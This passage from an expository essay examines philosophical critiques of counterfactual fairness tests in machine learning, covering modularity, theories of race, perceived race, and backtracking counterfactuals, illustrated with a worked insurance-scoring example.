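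Kusner and colleagues instead describe an intervention on race as a "notational shortcut" for many more specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. For example, researchers can change one aspect of race by randomising the names on job applications. Kusner and colleagues also consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, because a claim of unfairness depends on a plausible causal chain from race to the outcome.

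The shortcut is useful only if the modeller can say what it stands for. In the insurance model, being in group 1 makes a driver's car 2 points redder. Suppose 1.5 of those points come from growing up where red cars are popular, and 0.5 from dealers who steer customers they take to be in group 1 towards red cars. Ada's car scores 3. Without the dealers' steering it would have scored 2.5, and with a different upbringing as well it would have scored 1. The car-only score, $1.5X - 1.5$, falls from 3 to 2.25 in the first case and to 0 in the second. The surcharge applies to scores above 2, so she would still pay it in the first case but not in the second. "Had she been of another race" could mean either case, and the equation $X = 2A + U$ implicitly assumes the second.

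### When the effects are part of the category

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make an objection that would stand even if everyone accepted causes that nobody can manipulate. It concerns modularity, the assumption that each equation in a causal model describes a separate mechanism, so that one can change without disturbing the rest. The action step relies on this when it replaces one equation and keeps the others. Their argument has roughly this form:

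1. An arrow from sex to another variable implies that the two are distinct things, and that the link between them could change while sex and its other effects stayed the same.
2. Sex as a social category consists partly of the patterns that modellers draw as its effects, such as which careers people consider suitable for women.
3. Changing those patterns would therefore change what sex is, and with it how sex influences everything else.
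4. Causal models with a separate variable for sex therefore misdescribe it, and their counterfactuals are unreliable.

The second premise depends on the difference between causing something and being part of it. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the throw comes before the break. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it, and a molecule that loses one of its hydrogen atoms is no longer water.

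Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the point with religion. Suppose a modeller draws arrows from "Catholic" to belief in papal infallibility, to Sunday Mass and to belief in the resurrection of Christ. By modularity, the modeller could replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday synagogue service for every Catholic without changing what being Catholic means or its other effects. This is absurd, because these practices are much of what Catholicism is. They concede that an individual Catholic can skip Mass or reject papal infallibility, but their claim is about the category, which such individuals don't change.

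They think the diagram of Berkeley admissions contains the same mistake, because part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society is that people associate mathematics with men. In a society where as many women as men applied to study mathematics, sex would mean something different. They doubt that calculating how a university would treat women in that society shows whether it discriminates in ours.

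Pearl has faced similar complaints about physical systems. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright described the flow of gas in a carburettor with four equations that depend on shared parts of the mechanism, so nobody could change one equation alone. Pearl replied that a modeller can define an intervention on paper without having a tool to perform it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that intervening on a social category turns the object into something else whose effects nobody knows, so the problem isn't a missing tool.

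Silva calls a related argument an "old favorite zombie". As Silva summarizes it, race has many constitutive aspects and no single intervention obviously controls them all, so no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause. The conclusion doesn't follow, because an employer may well reject an application over one aspect, such as the name. Silva adds little beyond quoting a remark that many of the statisticians who deny that race and sex are causes have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying that race affects SAT scores. Where someone works is no evidence against their argument. Silva's summary also omits the premise that matters most to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, that the supposed effects are not separate from the category.

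Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept that premise and try to keep the causal model. They treat race as a high-level description of the more specific features that constitute it, much as temperature summarises the motion of many molecules. The modeller has to state which features constitute race, and only the remaining ones can be its effects. In the insurance case, someone who thinks that driving a red car is part of belonging to group 1 would have to say so, and a surcharge on red cars would then be a surcharge on race itself. Someone who thinks the car is only an effect would call the surcharge indirect. The framework doesn't settle whether the car is a constituent or an effect, but it identifies that as the point of disagreement.

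The objection is stronger against path-specific tests than against the basic test. Path-specific tests change an applicant's sex but hold her choice of department fixed, which is the separation that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. The basic test lets every descendant of $A$ change along with it. If group membership goes with a car 2 points redder, Ada's counterfactual car scores 1 whether the car is an effect of her race or a part of it. Álvarez and Ruggieri argue for this version of the test on the grounds that if race is a social construct that shapes other features, those features should change when race does.

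But the basic test still needs a remainder, $U$, that belongs to Ada and not to her race. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to see a push as violent when a Black man does it. If observers judge "aggressive driving" in the same way, race is already part of what a record of aggressiveness measures, and subtracting $2A$ will not give a trait that she would have kept in another group.

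### A theory of race inside the counterfactual

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) consider the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." Their case against treating such sentences as plain facts can be set out like this:

1. To find out whether the sentence is true, one has to decide what else about Nora would have been different.
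2. That depends on what being Latina is.
3. Scholars disagree about what race is, and some deny that races exist.
4. Anyone who computes the counterfactual has therefore already chosen a theory of race, usually without defending it or even noticing it.

Kasirzadeh and Smart describe three theories of race. Essentialists hold that biological features such as skin colour divide people into races, a view that scientists and philosophers have heavily criticised. Sceptics conclude that there are no races. Constructivists say that history and political power created racial categories, that these categories have real consequences, and that the concepts are worth keeping to fight injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that if the sceptics are right, a model has no race to change, and that if the constructivists are right, race can arguably be changed only as part of the fight against injustice. They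 conclude that essentialism may be the only one of the three theories that suits the test.

The first part of this case is stronger than the last. The modeller's choice of which features to treat as descendants of race does contain a view about race, and two modellers with different views would compute different counterfactual versions of the same person. But a constructivist could reasonably say that auditing a classifier for discrimination is part of the fight against injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe the test at one point as changing Nora's race and leaving everything else about her the same. That describes changing only the race column, whereas the three steps keep only what race does not influence. Kasirzadeh and Smart later ask how anyone knows which features those are, which is a better question.

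Kasirzadeh and Smart also worry that counterfactuals depend on a vague notion of similarity. On a theory by the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, a counterfactual is true if its conclusion holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which its condition is met. Many people accept that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust, even though a world in which the button failed and history went on as before looks far more like ours than one in ruins. Pearl answers that people experience the same world and so share a mental model of its causes, which they use to decide what to hold fixed. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people see society from different positions and form different models of it.

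As a remedy, they list ten kinds of question for designers to answer in advance. Designers should say, for example, which theory of race they have adopted, whom they consulted, what they lose by turning race into a variable, and whether the verdict would change if the counterfactual were evaluated differently. The answers would not make the test objective, but critics would at least know what to dispute.

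Sara Bernstein takes a more favourable view of such sentences in *Social Dependence*, a forthcoming paper. She discusses examples such as the claim that a police stop would have frightened someone more if they had been Black. If a person's race is essential to them, the condition is impossible. On the standard theory, every counterfactual with an impossible condition is trivially true, so it would be equally true that the stop would have frightened them less. Bernstein argues that some of these sentences are non-trivially true. If so, Ada's question can be meaningful even if Ada could not have been of another race, although an auditor still couldn't work out from this how red her car would have been.

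### Changing what the decision-maker believes

Many researchers avoid these problems by changing a belief about race instead of race itself. In Mary's lawsuit over the job she didn't get, the variable is likewise the interviewer's belief that she is gay. *Causal Inference in Statistics* describes a change in her actual orientation as "formally acceptable" but awkward to imagine.

This changes the action and prediction steps but not abduction. Action sets the interviewer's belief to "straight" from that moment in the interview. Mary earned her qualifications before then, so the belief can't have affected them, and prediction recomputes only the rest of the interview and the decision.

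The same change reverses both verdicts on the insurance scores. Let $P$ be the insurer's belief about a driver's race when it sets the price. Ada already owns her car by then, so the car is no longer a descendant of the attribute being tested. The car-and-race score becomes $3X - 6P$. An intermediate case changes how others perceive Ada from the day she bought the car, which removes the dealer's half point but not the effect of her upbringing.

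| When the change takes effect | Her car | Car-only score | Car-and-race score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| When the insurer sets the price | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| When the dealer sells her the car | 2.5 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| From birth | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The car-only score fails the original test but passes when only the insurer's belief about the driver's race changes. The car-and-race score does the opposite. Both scores fail the intermediate test. The second row repeats the column flip, which gave the wrong answer about how the insurer would have treated the same driver in another group, but correctly answers the narrower question of whether the insurer acted on a belief about her race.

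The narrower question may not help Ada much. She pays more because she drives a red car, and she drives one partly because of her race. A test that starts on the day of pricing holds fixed everything that happened to her before then. This may suit a court deciding whether one company broke the law, since the company didn't choose her upbringing. It suits a regulator less well if the regulator is worried that insurers are passing on the effects of other people's discrimination.

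A classifier also has no beliefs. The closest equivalent is the value of $A$ it takes as input, so a classifier that doesn't take $A$ as input passes automatically. An auditor could instead change the features that reveal race, such as a name, but would have to decide which features those are. If red cars are common enough in group 1 to reveal a driver's race, the auditor might have to change the car too.

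### What a perception of race contains

Kusner and colleagues regard "race perception" as one aspect of race that people can intervene on. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that this only moves the problem, because there is no agreed account of what people perceive when they perceive race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use a story about witches to develop this objection in their later paper.

Ursula, an anthropologist, visits a society that believes in witches to study how people react to them. She shows some people a woman with a pointed hat and a warty nose who waves a stick and moves her lips. She shows others a woman with a flat hat and no warts making the same movements, and records who screams. The first group probably saw a witch casting a spell with a wand, and the second a woman talking to herself and waving a branch. The belief that the woman was a witch changed what people took her to be doing,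 so it isn't possible to vary the belief and keep the perceived act the same.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think race works similarly. They cite experiments in which typically Black names lead people to assume a lower social position or a criminal record. Signs of social position also affect perceived race, since people are more likely to classify someone in expensive clothes as white. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore reject the usual view that a study can vary perceived race while holding all "non-race" features constant.

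A hypothetical loan officer approves applicants who seem to earn more than $50,000. When a file omits the income, the officer guesses $60,000 if the name is typically white and $45,000 if it is typically Black, and so approves the first applicant and refuses the second. A researcher who adds an income of $55,000 to both files will find that the officer approves both, and may report that race has no effect. If the guess about income is part of perceiving race, the researcher has removed part of the effect the study was meant to measure.

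A researcher may have a good reason to control for applicants' incomes, such as the view that only applicants with equal incomes are entitled to equal treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that nobody can study discrimination without such judgements, but they object when researchers present the choice of controls as purely technical. In their view, an empirical test of discrimination needs both a theory of what race is and a theory of what fair treatment requires.

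### Asking what would have led to another outcome

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024), Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich try to keep causal models without changing anyone's race. Loftus was also one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness. Their method uses backtracking counterfactuals, which leave every equation intact and explain a different outcome by different background conditions. We can then ask what would have had to be different for Ada, as a member of her own group, to avoid the surcharge, rather than what she would have paid in another group.

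The modeller first has to decide which alternative backgrounds to consider. A backtracking conditional, written $P_B(U^* \mid U)$, gives the probability of each alternative background $U^*$ for someone whose actual background is $U$. Bynum and colleagues suggest keeping the actual values of the background variables that a person couldn't change and varying those that they could. In the simplest version, the variables that can change take each value with the same probability as in the general population.

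| Step | Changing the attribute | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abduction: infer $U$ from the record | Cross-world abduction: infer $U$ and $U^*$ together from the record and the alternative outcome |
| 2 | Action: replace the equation for $A$ | Marginalisation: average over $U$, leaving a distribution for $U^*$ |
| 3 | Prediction: use $U$ in the changed equations | Prediction: use $U^*$ in the original equations |

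For Ada, the record gives $U = 1$. Suppose that drivers can change how aggressively they drive but not their race, and that aggressiveness is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The alternative outcome is a car-only score of at most 2. Her race stays at 1, so her car would score $2 + U^*$, and the condition becomes

$$1.5(2 + U^*) - 1.5 \le 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad U^* \le \tfrac13$$

The answer is a bell curve cut off at 0.33. Prediction then gives a car that scores at most 2.33. To avoid the surcharge, Ada would have to be at least two thirds of a point calmer. Dan, who is in group 0 and just as aggressive, doesn't pay the surcharge, and wouldn't until he became a point and a third more aggressive. For his group, the curve is cut off at 2.33.

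Bynum and colleagues turn such comparisons into criteria. A predictor gives the groups equal counterfactual opportunity if, for each outcome, the changeable variables that could lead to it have the same distribution in both groups. The car-only score fails because the two curves are cut off at different points. The car-and-race score passes because it equals $3U$, so drivers in both groups avoid the surcharge when $U^*$ is at most two thirds. These results match those of the original test, but without changing anyone's race. A second set of criteria compares effort, the distance between a person's actual situation and the situations that would give the other outcome.

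The verdict depends on which variables the modeller includes. If opportunity covers the car as well as the driver's aggressiveness, the car-and-race score fails too, because group 1 drivers who avoid the surcharge still have redder cars. Even a random price would fail. Bynum and colleagues found the same dependence in invented data on job applicants of different ages. Every predictor that ignored age and age-related circumstances passed when age group didn't affect applicants' qualifications, but none passed when it affected one of them. On the law school data, they tried a random predictor, an ordinary one, one that ignored race and sex, and one built to be counterfactually fair. All four failed when the entrance test counted as part of a student's opportunity. They conclude that a new classifier can't correct such an imbalance and that only changing whatever produced it could.

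The method never intervenes on race or on anything else, so it avoids the assumption that race is modular. But the modeller still needs an equation for how race affects cars, and critics who think the car is part of the category could object to that equation as before. Someone must also decide what a person can change, which may be as controversial as deciding what race is. And although Ada learns how she could have paid less as a member of her own group, she still doesn't know whether the insurer would have charged her less in another group. That was her original question, and it is close to the one the Carson court asked.

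### Does the counterfactual explain what is wrong?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue in a 2020 paper that failing a counterfactual test can't be what makes sex discrimination distinctively wrong. Their example is an admissions officer who rejects everyone with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. Each rejected applicant would have been admitted with different earlobes, so the officer fails the three-step test as clearly as one who rejects women. Rejecting people for their earlobes is irrational and unkind, but earlobes have no social meaning. If schools and families began to steer children with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the same rejections would become the same kind of discrimination as rejecting women.

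Supporters of the test can accept much of this. Kusner and colleagues take the list of protected attributes as given, and Silva calls the choice a value judgement that no automated procedure should make. The test then only has to detect whether a decision depends on an attribute that people have already decided to protect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would reply that deciding what to protect can't be separated from testing whether a decision depends on it. In their view, sex is worth protecting because of a set of social patterns, so a modeller who draws those patterns as mere effects of sex leaves the reason for protecting it out of the variable. They would prefer diagrams of what makes up a category, which could help people ask how its meaning would change if some of its parts changed.

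Hu has continued this work. The abstract of Hu's April 2026 talk, *Racial difference and difference-making*, describes a tension between two widely held views. Most scholars now think of race as a category defined by social inequalities, while under the leading theories of causation, a cause makes a difference when conditions are otherwise equal. If inequalities define race, it is hard to say what "otherwise equal" could mean for two people of different races. Hu's draft chapter, *Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena*, examines the popular approach of equating the causal effects of race with the effects of discrimination.

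Another of Hu's papers, listed as forthcoming in the PhilPeople directory of philosophers' work, is about what it is to act on the basis of race as a reason. This is a promising question about the loan officer, who may have had a reason for refusing an applicant and could try to explain it. It is harder to apply to the insurer's formula, which has no reasons. The car-only score gives redness a weight of 1.5 because a regression produced that number. Anyone applying a reasons-based account of discrimination would have to examine the people who chose the data and decided to use the result, and those people may never have thought about Ada's race.
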